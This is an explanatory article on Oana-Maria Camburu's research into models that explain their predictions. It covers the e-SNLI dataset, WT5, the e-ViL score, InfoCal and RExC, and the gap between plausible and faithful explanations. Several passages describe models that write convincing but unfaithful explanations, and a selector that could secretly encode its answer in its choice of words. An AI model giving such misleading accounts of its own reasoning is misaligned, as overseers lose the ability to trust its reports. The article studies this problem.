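# Oana-Maria Camburu's research on models that predict and explain

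## Models that explain their own predictions, and how the explanations are judged

Most neural networks return only an answer, computed using millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons. One response is to train the model to produce an explanation along with its answer. Researchers call a free-text justification of a sentence or two a natural language explanation (NLE). It is hard to tell whether such an explanation describes how the model reached its answer or is merely something a person would find convincing.

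Oana-Maria Camburu, an assistant professor in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, has co-written a series of papers on models that explain their own predictions. Her doctorate at the University of Oxford was on explaining deep neural networks. She did a postdoc there and then held a research fellowship at University College London. The notice for her King's College London NLP seminar, *Thoughts You Can Trust?* (2025), lists her main interests as explainability, AI safety and alignment.

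### Why explain in ordinary language

A model can get a high test score for bad reasons. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but inspection showed that it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

In the talk *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu gives several reasons for wanting models to explain their predictions in sentences. People can read sentences without training, whereas a study of 197 data scientists found that few could accurately describe the charts made by feature-importance tools, which score each part of the input by its contribution to the answer. Sentences can also supply reasoning and background knowledge that the input lacks. They suit dialogue too. A passenger can ask a self-driving car why it stopped,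 learn that someone is crossing, and ask a follow-up question. Finally, human-written explanations carry more information than labels alone, so training on them might make a model more accurate and more robust.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Studies finding that data scientists struggle with charts do not show that sentences would serve them better, and Camburu and Akata's *Natural-XAI* tutorial slides list repeating such studies with natural language explanations as future work. Training with explanations also made almost no difference to accuracy in the first result, where the 2018 model scored 83.96% with them and 84.01% without.

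### Natural language inference and e-SNLI

Much of this research uses natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts how they relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labeled a contradiction. The human-written explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

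That example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset Camburu led that adds explanations to the roughly 570,000 labelled sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 crowd workers to write the explanations. Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of the highlighted words. Software blocked copies of the premise or hypothesis. A later filter caught formulaic explanations, such as "just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other, and workers redid these, about 11% of the total. The researchers graded a random 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers often justified only one of several points.

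The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI were shown a label and explained why it was right. The dataset doesn't describe how any model works, so a model trained on it learns to write what a person would write, which may or may not match how the model chose its label.

Camburu and her co-authors argued that explanations are harder to fake than labels. Earlier work had shown that a network given only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels ("sleeping" with contradiction, for example). Camburu and colleagues trained one hypothesis-only network to label and another to explain. On the first 100 test pairs, the labeling network got 66 labels right, while the explaining network scored 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit. Camburu and Akata infer from this that a good explanation may justifiably raise trust in the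 model that produced it.

This inference is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that writing a correct explanation usually takes both sentences, not that a model given both uses them to choose the label. The same network could choose the label from the word "sleeping" alone and still write the explanation from a proper reading of the pair.

The 2018 paper also tested two orders of prediction and explanation. A model that predicted first and then explained kept its accuracy, but the researchers judged only 34.68% of its explanations correct. A model that explained first, and passed only the explanation to a second network for labelling, reached 64.27% correct explanations but lost about two points of accuracy. This second design may be less faithful than it looks. The label has to pass through the explanation, but the wording of e-SNLI explanations tends to reveal the label. For example,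 "cannot be X and Y at the same time" signals contradiction whatever X and Y are. A network given only the explanation could recover the label 96.83% of the time.

People had to judge the explanations from the start, because automatic scoring did not reliably show whether they were correct. Human explanations scored 22.51 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, when compared with other people's explanations of the same pair. The predict-first model scored 22.40, even though about two thirds of its explanations were wrong. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), which proposes stricter explanation tasks, makes the same criticism of automatic scoring and calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explainable inference.

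Several of the later papers also use ComVE, a task from *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020). A model reads two statements, such as one in which John puts a turkey into a fridge and one in which he puts an elephant into it, then picks the one that goes against common sense and gives the reason.

### Selected words, written sentences and WT5

Instead of a written sentence, a model can give an extractive rationale as its explanation. This is the part of the input, such as certain words, that the model selects as the basis of its answer. For a film review in which a couple "both thought the acting was terrible", the last four words are a good rationale for the label "negative". InfoCal, a model from 2021, selects words in this way.

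Selecting part of the input as an explanation fails when the reason is not in the text. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no span of the sentence contains that fact. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) makes the same point about natural language inference. If the premise describes a child on a swing with a woman behind her, and the hypothesis mentions a daughter, highlighting "child" and "daughter" does not explain that the child need not be the woman's daughter.

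Explanations also differ in where they come from. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation for a model that is already trained; feature-importance scores are the usual example. A self-rationalizing model is trained to produce both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn against assuming that an explanation better reflects how the model reached its answer just because the same network produced both. They point out that a large network could learn to label well and to imitate human explanations well without the two skills sharing any information inside it.

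WT5, the self-rationalizing model that Narang's team built at Google, became a standard baseline for later work, largely because it is simple. It starts from T5, a language model that handles every task by taking text as input and producing text as output. The researchers put the word "explain" in front of the input and train the model to write the label, then the marker "explanation:", then the reason. For a negative film review, the target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the model writes only the label, so it can also learn from examples that have no explanations.

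The larger of two versions, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Narang and colleagues showed each of 100 of its explanations to five crowd workers and counted an explanation as good if most of them agreed that it supported the label. They counted 90% of the model's explanations as good, compared with 78% of the human-written ones in the dataset.

Raters scored WT5's explanations higher than those of the people it learned from, which should make readers question what the ratings measured. WT5 generates its label before its explanation, so the text of the explanation cannot have helped produce the label and can at best describe what did. Narang and colleagues concede that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" without accurately accounting for its decision.

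### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches one that people gave. Some papers call this quality, including *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the model RExC. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer.

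*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. It answers "to be helpful". Suppose the answer changes to "to take credit" when the sentence says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. Only that word was added, so it caused the change, and a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy. If the model instead writes that people who finish a colleague's work often want the recognition, most readers would accept the explanation, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the secrecy.

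Faithfulness is hard to observe without an experiment of that kind, so researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as contradictions between a model's explanations. Camburu describes a model that finds an animal in an image "because dogs are animals" and then denies that the image shows a Husky "because dogs are not animals". Either at least one explanation misreports the model's reasoning, or the reasoning itself was faulty. Her group automated the search for such pairs. For each explanation, the method lists statements that contradict it and looks for an input that makes the model write one of them. Applied to the 2018 model with the best explanations, it succeeded on 4.51% of the e-SNLI test set. The method does not show whether the explanations or the reasoning is at fault, and a model could pass it with explanations that are consistent with each other but unfaithful.

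### The e-ViL score

The usual measure of plausibility comes from *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark by Maxime Kayser, Camburu and others for tasks that combine images and text. Annotators first answer the question themselves, and the researchers discard the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong. The annotators then rate whether the explanation justifies the answer as yes, weak yes, weak no or no. These ratings count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the e-ViL score is their average, scaled to 100.

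Suppose ten ratings consist of five yes, three weak yes, one weak no and one no. The sum is 5 + 2 + 1/3 + 0, or 7.33, and dividing by ten gives 0.733, a score of 73.3. Seven yes, one weak no and two no would give the same score with twice as many no ratings, so it helps when a paper also reports the shares of yes and no ratings. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, since even the human-written explanations in the original benchmark averaged 79.3. The best model averaged 68.5.

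The annotators see the input, the answer and the explanation but not the model's workings, so the score cannot measure faithfulness, which *e-ViL* explicitly leaves to future work. Its results give reason for caution, because the explanations from one of the four models, RVT, averaged 62.8, ahead of two others at 59.2 and 60.1, even though RVT took in little information from the image. The researchers attribute this to RVT's language model, which had learned to write convincing explanations without relying much on the image.

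These studies also usually rate explanations only where the model's answer was correct. Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2021) justify this in *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* by saying that nobody expects a model to support a wrong label with a correct explanation. *e-ViL* calls this a simplification and adds an overall score in which every explanation of a wrong answer counts as 0. For example, on questions about film stills, a model called PJ-X scored 52.7 for its explanations but answered only 39.0% of the questions correctly, which brings its overall score down to 20.6.

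Counting explanations for wrong answers as 0 still does not examine them. Someone relying on a model does not know which of its answers are wrong, so a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer could mislead them. The usual scoring also gives no credit to an explanation that is useful because it helps a reader spot the error. Camburu and colleagues describe a pair that their model wrongly labelled neutral, with an explanation that left out the premise's mention of people "facing the camera". A reader could see from it what the model had apparently missed.

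The restriction also makes models harder to compare, because raters judge each model only on the questions it answered correctly. A weak model's set probably has a larger share of easy questions, which may also be easier to explain.

### The papers by date

The years are those of publication; RExC and the transfer study first appeared online in 2021.

- 2018: Camburu and colleagues release e-SNLI.
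- 2020: Narang and colleagues train WT5 to write a label and then an explanation.
- 2020: Wang and colleagues run ComVE as a shared task for competing systems.
- 2021: *e-ViL* sets out a common way for people to rate explanations.
- 2021: InfoCal selects the words behind a prediction.
- 2022: Majumder and colleagues present RExC, which draws on a commonsense knowledge model.
- 2022: Yordanov and colleagues carry explanation skills from e-SNLI to tasks with only 50 training explanations.
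- 2024: SparseFit learns to explain from a few examples by adjusting a small share of a model's parameters.
- 2026: Cheah and colleagues reward models for disclosing what changed their answers.

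## InfoCal: selecting the words behind a prediction, compared with words people marked

One way to tie an answer to its explanation is to split the model in two. A selector picks some words from the input, called the extractive rationale, and a predictor answers from those words alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this selector-predictor design for text in 2016. Its appeal is that a word the selector leaves out never reaches the predictor.

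Both networks usually learn from examples labelled with only the right answer, not with the words that matter. In *Learning from the Best*, Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) argue that this gives the selector too little to learn from. Their example is a Chinese criminal case in which a man took a mobile phone from a bag on a balcony. When the selector passes on the words a person would choose, the predictor gives theft a probability of 0.99. When the selector misses "he stole a VIVO X9", the probability falls to 0.64. The lower probability indicates a poor selection but doesn't identify the missing words, and a long case description allows an enormous number of other selections.

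### How InfoCal trains the selector

InfoCal, the model that Sha and colleagues built, adds an ordinary network that reads the whole text and serves as a guide during training.

The selector gives each word a probability of being kept. InfoCal then samples a mask, with a value near 1 for each kept word and near 0 for each dropped word, and multiplies the words' numerical representations by it. A strict choice between 0 and 1 would hinder training, because a network learns from how small changes to its parameters would change its error. InfoCal therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and turns the results into mask values that vary smoothly. The predictor computes a summary vector (a list of numbers) from the masked text, and then an answer. The loss L_sp is high when the predictor gives the correct answer a low probability.

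The guiding network, or guider, has the same architecture as the predictor but takes the full text as input. It also computes a summary vector and an answer, and has its own loss, L_guide. The two networks have separate parameters except in the final layer, which turns a vector into an answer. Because they share this layer, both vectors have to represent the answer in a form it can use.

Without some limit, the selector could keep every word and the guider could store far more than it needs. InfoCal applies an information bottleneck to both, which is a penalty on information about the input that does not help with the answer. For the selector, the penalty L_ib compares each word's probability *p* of being kept with a low default rate *r*, and adds up this quantity over all the words:

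*p* log(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

In the beer-review experiment described below, *r* was 0.001. A word with a 0.9 probability of being kept adds about 5.9 to the penalty, while a word at the default rate adds nothing. The guider's vector is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both computed from the text. Its penalty, L_mi, is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − 2 log σ). If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every text, the penalty is zero and the vector is pure noise. Any information the vector carries about the text therefore increases the penalty.

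Next, a discriminator network receives one summary vector at a time and learns to tell whether it came from the guider or the predictor. The loss L_g is high when the discriminator can recognise the predictor's vector, which pushes the selector and predictor to produce vectors like the guider's. In the theft case, the guider's vector should reflect the stealing, and a vector computed without "he stole a VIVO X9" would probably look different. The selector thus gets some feedback about missing information as well as about the answer. This feedback is indirect because the discriminator classifies summary vectors and does not identify individual words.

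The last component favours fluent phrases. A language model, trained beforehand to estimate how likely each word is given the words before it, supplies this penalty:

L_lm = −Σ m_(i−1) log p(m_i x_i | preceding words)

Here x_i is the word at position *i* and m_i is its mask value. The penalty applies after each kept word and grows when what follows is improbable. Dropping the next word leaves a blank, which is an improbable continuation, so breaking off a phrase raises the penalty. Sha and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a run of consecutive words has a lower penalty than the same number of scattered words. Earlier methods also encouraged selecting neighbouring words, but treated all neighbours alike. The language model assigns a higher probability to "He stole" than to a pair such as a full stop followed by "He".

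The total loss is:

J = L_sp + L_guide + λ_ib L_ib + λ_mi L_mi + λ_g L_g + λ_lm L_lm

The researchers chose each weight λ by trying a range of values. For the beer reviews, they used 0.0003 for λ_ib, 0.1 for λ_mi, 1 for λ_g and 0.005 for λ_lm. Training alternates between reducing J and improving the discriminator. After training, only the selector and predictor run.

### Beer reviews and the comparison with HardKuma

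The main competing method to InfoCal was HardKuma, which Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov published in 2019. The selector from 2016 in effect flips a weighted coin for each word. A coin flip does not vary smoothly, so training has to rely on noisy estimates from trial selections. HardKuma replaces the coin with a draw from a continuous distribution, stretched and clipped so that exact 0s and 1s both come up often. This turns most words fully off or fully on, but training can still track how the draw changes with the parameters. HardKuma also has a penalty that encourages the model to select or drop neighbouring words together.

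Sha and colleagues compared the methods on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where people separately rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). The model predicts the rating for one aspect and selects the words behind its prediction. In 994 test reviews, people had marked the words relevant to each aspect.

Precision is the percentage of selected words that people also marked. Recall is the percentage of marked words that the model selected. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For appearance, InfoCal had a precision of 98.5 and a recall of 73.2, so its F1 is 84.0.

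| Aspect | HardKuma: precision / recall / F1 | InfoCal: precision / recall / F1 | InfoCal F1 without the guider | InfoCal F1 without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 98.1 / 65.1 / 78.3 | 98.5 / 73.2 / 84.0 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Smell | 96.8 / 31.5 / 47.5 | 95.6 / 45.6 / 61.7 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Palate | 89.8 / 48.6 / 63.1 | 89.6 / 59.8 / 71.7 | 65.2 | 60.4 |

InfoCal and the method it was compared with both select almost only words that people marked, but InfoCal finds more of them, so its advantage is entirely in recall. Its rating predictions were about as accurate as those of earlier methods.

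The last two columns come from ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. Removing the guider, along with the losses that depend on it, cuts InfoCal's lead over HardKuma on appearance from 5.7 points to 1.6, and the pattern is similar for the other two aspects. These results support the paper's main idea. Removing the language model hurts performance even more, but when Sha and colleagues replaced it with HardKuma's simpler penalty on neighbouring words, F1 fell by only 1.2 to 3.2 points. Pushing the model to select whole phrases seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because people mark whole phrases, while how this is done seems to matter much less.

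The size of InfoCal's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. On smell, HardKuma and InfoCal both kept about 7% of the words, and people had marked about 96% of what each kept. Their recall on the same reviews should therefore be about equal, but it is 31.5 for HardKuma and 45.6 for InfoCal. Averaging the scores review by review could explain part of the gap. Another part may arise because Sha and colleagues copied the baselines' precision from the HardKuma paper but took recall from their own runs. They also used human markings to select the version of each model with the best recall on a development set, as long as its precision stayed above a threshold. For InfoCal, the threshold was 2% below the previous best. The markings therefore had some influence on the result, although the training loss does not use them.

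### Chinese criminal cases

The second experiment used CAIL2018, a collection of criminal cases published by the Supreme People's Court of China. A model reads a description of the facts and predicts the applicable law article, the charge and which of 11 ranges the length of the sentence falls into. The collection has a small version with about 114,000 cases and a big one with about 1.6 million.

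On the small version, InfoCal kept 14% of the words and predicted the law article with 83.4% accuracy and the charge with 84.9%. HardKuma, also keeping 14%, reached 78.3% and 77.8%. Both models were much less accurate at predicting the length of the defendant's sentence. InfoCal kept 30% of the words and was right 35.8% of the time, against 34.0% for HardKuma.

InfoCal even beat the version of HardKuma that used every word, which reached 80.7% on law articles. Sha and colleagues take this as a sign of how important the selected words are. But the selected words can't fully explain the result, because a version of InfoCal without the guider or the selector's bottleneck, which also used every word, scored 84.1%. A fairer comparison is how much accuracy each method loses by selecting words. On law articles, InfoCal loses 0.7 points and HardKuma loses 2.4. On charges, InfoCal loses 0.1 points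 and HardKuma loses 3.3.

Models that learn all three tasks together still beat InfoCal on most measures, though they do not provide rationales. The strongest, MPBFN-WCA, beat InfoCal on every measure in both versions of the data, scoring 88.3% on law articles and 41.4% on sentence length in the small version. On the big version, where InfoCal kept 20% of the words for law articles and charges, the gap narrowed to about two points on those tasks (95.6% against 97.8% for law articles).

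Nobody had marked the important words in these cases, so six undergraduates at Peking University rated the rationales for 300 cases per task on usefulness, completeness and fluency, each from 1 to 5. For charges, InfoCal averaged 4.65, 3.89 and 4.23, and HardKuma averaged 4.01, 3.26 and 3.44. For law articles, InfoCal and HardKuma scored nearly the same on usefulness (4.72 and 4.65), but InfoCal's rationales were again rated more complete (3.78 and 3.21).

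According to the appendix to the extended version of *Learning from the Best* (2020), students rated whether the selected words were useful and sufficient to explain the *correct* label. A 5 for usefulness meant that they could give the correct label from those words alone. The ratings did not take the model's own prediction into account, so a high score means that the words support the correct charge well, which is a form of plausibility.

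### What the journal version adds

*Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* (Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2023), a longer version of the paper, adds two more methods to the beer-review comparison, and InfoCal has the highest F1 on all three aspects. It also tests a variant that uses the guider only to compare the size of the two networks' errors. With that change, F1 on appearance drops to 68.9, so the benefit seems to come from matching the summary vectors and not merely from having a second network.

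The results were less favourable to InfoCal in a new test on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. InfoCal's F1 for individual words was 49.3, slightly above HardKuma's 48.5. The researchers quote 49.7 for BERT, a language model trained beforehand on a large amount of text, when its most heavily weighted words served as the rationale. BERT also classified the posts more accurately, at 69.0% against InfoCal's 63.0%.

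The journal version also reports two measures that do not depend on human markings. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted answer falls when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. On charges, InfoCal scored 0.425 for comprehensiveness and −0.067 for sufficiency, compared with 0.312 and −0.034 for HardKuma. These measures come closer to measuring faithfulness because they test how the model responds to changes in its input. However, they are hard to interpret for this design. If the probabilities come from the predictor, which trained only on selected words, then the full text and the text without the rationale are both unfamiliar inputs, and one would expect it to be more confident on the rationale alone.

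Sha and colleagues write that they "do not currently guarantee the faithfulness of the provided explanations" and that nobody should use the model for real legal judgments. Faithfulness also matters in medicine, where *Rationale production to support clinical decision-making* (Taylor, 2021) applied InfoCal to hospital discharge notes to predict whether patients would be readmitted.

### Can the selector give the answer away?

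Agreement with human markings is evidence only that a rationale is plausible. For the classifier that recognised texts about atheism by their message headers, a faithful rationale would consist of words like "Posting" and have almost no overlap with the words people mark. A model can also score well by selecting the words people would choose, even when its answer depends on something else.

The selector-predictor design is supposed to rule that out, since the predictor receives only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the selector receives the whole text, so it can predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For instance, it might select words near the beginning of a review when the answer is positive and near the end when it is negative, or commas for one answer and full stops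 for the other. The predictor could then learn to decode the pattern and ignore what the words mean. This can happen without anyone intending it, because ordinary training rewards any arrangement between the two networks that produces right answers.

To test whether such signals occur, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's answers from only the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, it matched the answers of the 2016 selector-predictor model 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On news stories in four categories, it matched HardKuma's answers 42.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

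These results fall well short of a complete code, and a selection pattern can correlate with the answer even when the selector works as intended. For example, if people who dislike a film tend to leave their verdict until the end, the selector should select the end more often in negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their test shows only that the predictor might use the signal, not that it does.

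Their other case is harder to detect. In a fictional review, the writer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it was so short. A selector could base its answer on the word "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor only because that word leads the predictor to the same answer. The rationale would look sensible and agree with human markings, but it would omit the word that determined the answer. Comparing rationales with human markings could not reveal this, however large the test set.

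Because the predictor sees only the selected words, an unselected word can affect the answer only by affecting the selection. But that exception is large, because the network that selects 7% of the words reads all of them. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit of information, which the network could convey by choosing between two equally suitable phrases. Even without any signalling, a rationale indicates which words contributed but not how the network combined them, as Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *This Reads Like That*.

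Jacovi and Goldberg did not test InfoCal. Its language-model penalty probably discourages the selector from using scattered commas as a code for the answer, but the selector could still signal the answer by the position of a phrase. The discriminator could encourage such signals, since one way to bring the predictor's vector closer to the guider's is to pass on the answer in any form the predictor can decode.

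Some later methods keep the two networks but are designed to make signalling harder. One adds a third network that predicts the answer from the discarded words, and trains the selector to make those predictions fail, so the selector would be penalized for discarding "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose that the model answer first and then select words as evidence for that answer.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single network that classifies the complete text and, in the same pass, scores each word's importance for each possible answer. To train the scores, they fade out the low-scoring words and feed the result back into the network, which should still give the right answer. They then fade out the high-scoring words instead, which should make the right answer improbable. The network does not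 learn to classify these altered texts, so here too the selected words cannot determine the answer.

The new model's classifier sees every word, so the original guarantee no longer holds, and researchers have to test whether the high-scoring words drove its answer. On film reviews, the new model scored far better than the 2016 design on comprehensiveness (0.851 against 0.210), classified more accurately and agreed more closely with human markings. On abstracts from biology papers, it again scored better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency (0.088 against −0.052, where lower is better). Brinner and Zarrieß did not include InfoCal in either comparison.

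## RExC: explanations built on background knowledge, tested by ratings and altered inputs

InfoCal can only point to words already in the text. For the premise "Two men are competing in a bicycle race" and the hypothesis "People are riding bikes", the label is entailment partly because people in a bicycle race ride bikes, which neither sentence states. RExC, a model presented by Majumder and colleagues in 2022, uses the words it selects to look up background knowledge, then uses that knowledge to write an explanation.

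### Five steps from the input to the answer

For the bicycle race, RExC works as follows.

1. A network selects words from the two sentences: "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes". It uses HardKuma, InfoCal's main competitor, to switch each word on or off.
2. RExC sends each unbroken run of selected words, such as "bicycle race", to a knowledge model, which returns a large pool of knowledge snippets. These are short statements such as "bicycle race requires bikes", "men are people" and "bicycle race needs helmet".
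3. A second HardKuma selector picks the snippets that help with this pair, here the first two.
4. A language model reads the chosen snippets along with the original sentences and writes the explanation, "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes".
5. A final layer takes numerical representations of the explanation and of the original sentences, and gives the answer, entailment.

The knowledge model for text is COMET, a language model that Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned on commonsense statements. Each statement has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "take a nap", "causes", "have energy". COMET learned to generate the object from the other two parts, so it can also complete statements about subjects that were not in its training data. The training statements came from ATOMIC, a collection of 877,000 statements about everyday events, and ConceptNet,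 a database of general knowledge. On ATOMIC events, human raters accepted 77.5% of COMET's statements when it generated only its best one for each query, but 56.5% when it generated ten. A model that uses COMET to generate many snippets will therefore get a lot of poor ones, which is a good reason to have the third step.

For images, RExC selects patches and queries *VisualCOMET* (2020), which infers what probably happened before a still image, what will happen next and what the people in it intend. When asked where two people in a film still were, RExC predicted a hospital room. It selected the snippets "Hospital room has hospital beds" and "Hospital has nurses", and generated the explanation "There are hospital beds and nurses in the room".

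The training data contain the right answers and human-written explanations. Nobody marks which words or snippets RExC should select, so it has to learn this from how the selections affect the answer and the explanation. The knowledge model stays frozen, because updating it brought little improvement, and all the other parts train together. The loss for selecting words is:

L₁ = −E + λ₀ Σ z_i + λ₁ Σ |z_i − z_(i+1)|

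Here z_i is 1 if the model keeps word *i* and 0 if it drops it, but it can also take values in between. E rises as the model gives a higher probability to the right answer and the human-written explanation. It is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, and is easier to compute than the logarithm itself. The λ₀ term penalises every word kept, and the λ₁ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping. Majumder's team set both weights to 1, so keeping four neighbouring words in the middle of a text adds 4 + 2 = 6 to the loss, while keeping four isolated words adds 4 + 8 = 12. A similar loss for the snippets, L₂, adds 0.9 for each one kept and nothing for switches. The total loss is 0.4 L₁ + 0.6 L₂.

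*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists RExC among recent attempts to make written explanations more faithful. The design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the final layer receives the original input as well as the explanation, so RExC could predict the label from the two input sentences alone. The explain-first model from 2018 had to predict the label from the explanation.

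It makes sense to let RExC's final layer see the input, because people's explanations often leave out whatever the question already contains. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer commonsense questions from the answer options and a human-written explanation, and another that also saw the question. The first got 68.6% right and the second 80.8%. Seeing the input therefore probably makes RExC's final layer more accurate, but it also means the explanation isn't guaranteed to affect the prediction. The slides for Majumder and colleagues' conference talk call the selection of snippets a "soft bottleneck", which is a fair name because information can bypass it.

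### Accuracy and human ratings

The researchers tested RExC on five tasks. Besides e-SNLI and ComVE, they used COSe, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions; e-SNLI-VE, in which a photograph replaces the premise; and VCR, which asks about film stills. For each model and dataset, they collected 250 examples that the model had answered correctly, and two people rated each explanation.

| Task | Accuracy: best model without explanations | Accuracy: RExC | e-ViL score: best earlier model | e-ViL score: RExC | e-ViL score: human-written |
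|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 97.2 | 67.7 | 87.3 | 91.6 |
| e-SNLI | 93.1 | 92.9 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| COSe | 83.7 | 83.6 | 73.0 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 79.5 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 90.6 |
| VCR | 81.6 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 95.8 |

On the three text tasks, RExC is about as accurate as the best models that don't explain their answers. It is more accurate than such models on e-SNLI-VE and less accurate on VCR. Even on VCR, it is far more accurate than the best earlier model that explained its answers, which got 69.8% right.

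The gains in the ratings are larger, and examples suggest why. Given the ComVE pair "Coffee stimulates people" and "Coffee depresses people", the best earlier model correctly rejected the second statement, but its explanation, "Coffee does not depress people", only denies it. RExC gave a reason, "Coffee contains caffeine and is a popular stimulant".

Scores are comparable only within a study. PJ-X, for example, scored 52.7 on film stills in the original e-ViL benchmark but 73.9 here. The human score of 98.1 on e-SNLI looks wrong. Raters reportedly answered yes for 94.1% of those explanations and no for 2.7%. Even if all the other ratings were a weak yes, the score would be 96.2, so at least one of these figures must be mistaken, and RExC may be closer to the human level than the table suggests. On COSe, RExC scored above the human-written explanations, as WT5 once did on e-SNLI. RExC's result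 partly reflects the dataset, because the COSe explanations are the lowest rated of the five human sets.

Raters might also prefer longer explanations. On e-SNLI, 73% of RExC's explanations were longer than WT5's. Majumder and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between length and rating among RExC's explanations, and concluded that length did not distort the comparison. The weak correlation makes a large effect of length unlikely, but because it was measured within one model, it isn't a direct test of whether length explains the difference in ratings between RExC and WT5.

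The words RExC selects match human markings better than those selected by earlier models. Its F1 for individual words is 73.5 on e-SNLI, against a previous best of 70.2, and 56.1 on COSe, against 51.9. The earlier scores, reported in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), are from a model trained on the human markings. RExC was not trained on them, but it had some indirect help because the e-SNLI explanations reuse many of the words that their writers highlighted.

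### What each part adds

The ablations show which parts produce the higher ratings. All the figures below are e-ViL scores.

| Version of RExC | ComVE | e-SNLI | COSe | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.3 | 94.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| No snippet selection | 84.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| No word selection | 67.2 | 83.4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| No word selection and no knowledge | 66.6 | 82.9 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
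| Retrieves knowledge from a database | 62.2 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Trained without human explanations | 65.8 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 78.9 |

Snippet selection adds only one to three points. Word selection matters much more, and without it the knowledge adds only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Background knowledge seems to help only if the model selects the right words to query. No version had word selection without knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the gain word selection would bring by itself. The version with neither scores no higher than the best earlier models, which suggests that RExC's lead does not come from a better underlying language model.

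The retrieval version replaces COMET with a search of ConceptNet, or of a similar database for images. The search found nothing for 23% of e-SNLI cases, whereas COMET can generate a statement about any phrase. On ComVE, the retrieval version did worse than a version with no background knowledge.

The version without human explanations learns only from the right answers and shows its selected snippets as the explanation. Raters preferred these snippets to the explanations of the best earlier models on four of the five tasks, even though the earlier models had trained on full sets of human explanations. The snippets read less fluently, but they are evidence about faithfulness. With no human explanations to imitate, the model must have learned to choose snippets because they helped it answer. Majumder and his co-authors expect the approach to work only where good explanations consist mostly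 of background knowledge.

In the ablations on e-SNLI, word selection and knowledge together raise the explanation rating by 12 points but accuracy by only 0.7, from 92.2% to 92.9%, so the model can get almost all the right answers without them. On VCR, they raise accuracy from 69.8% to 79.5%, so they improve the answers considerably as well as the explanations. If any of RExC's explanations are faithful, I would look for them first in tasks like VCR, where the knowledge changes what the model gets right.

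### Removing words and adding noise

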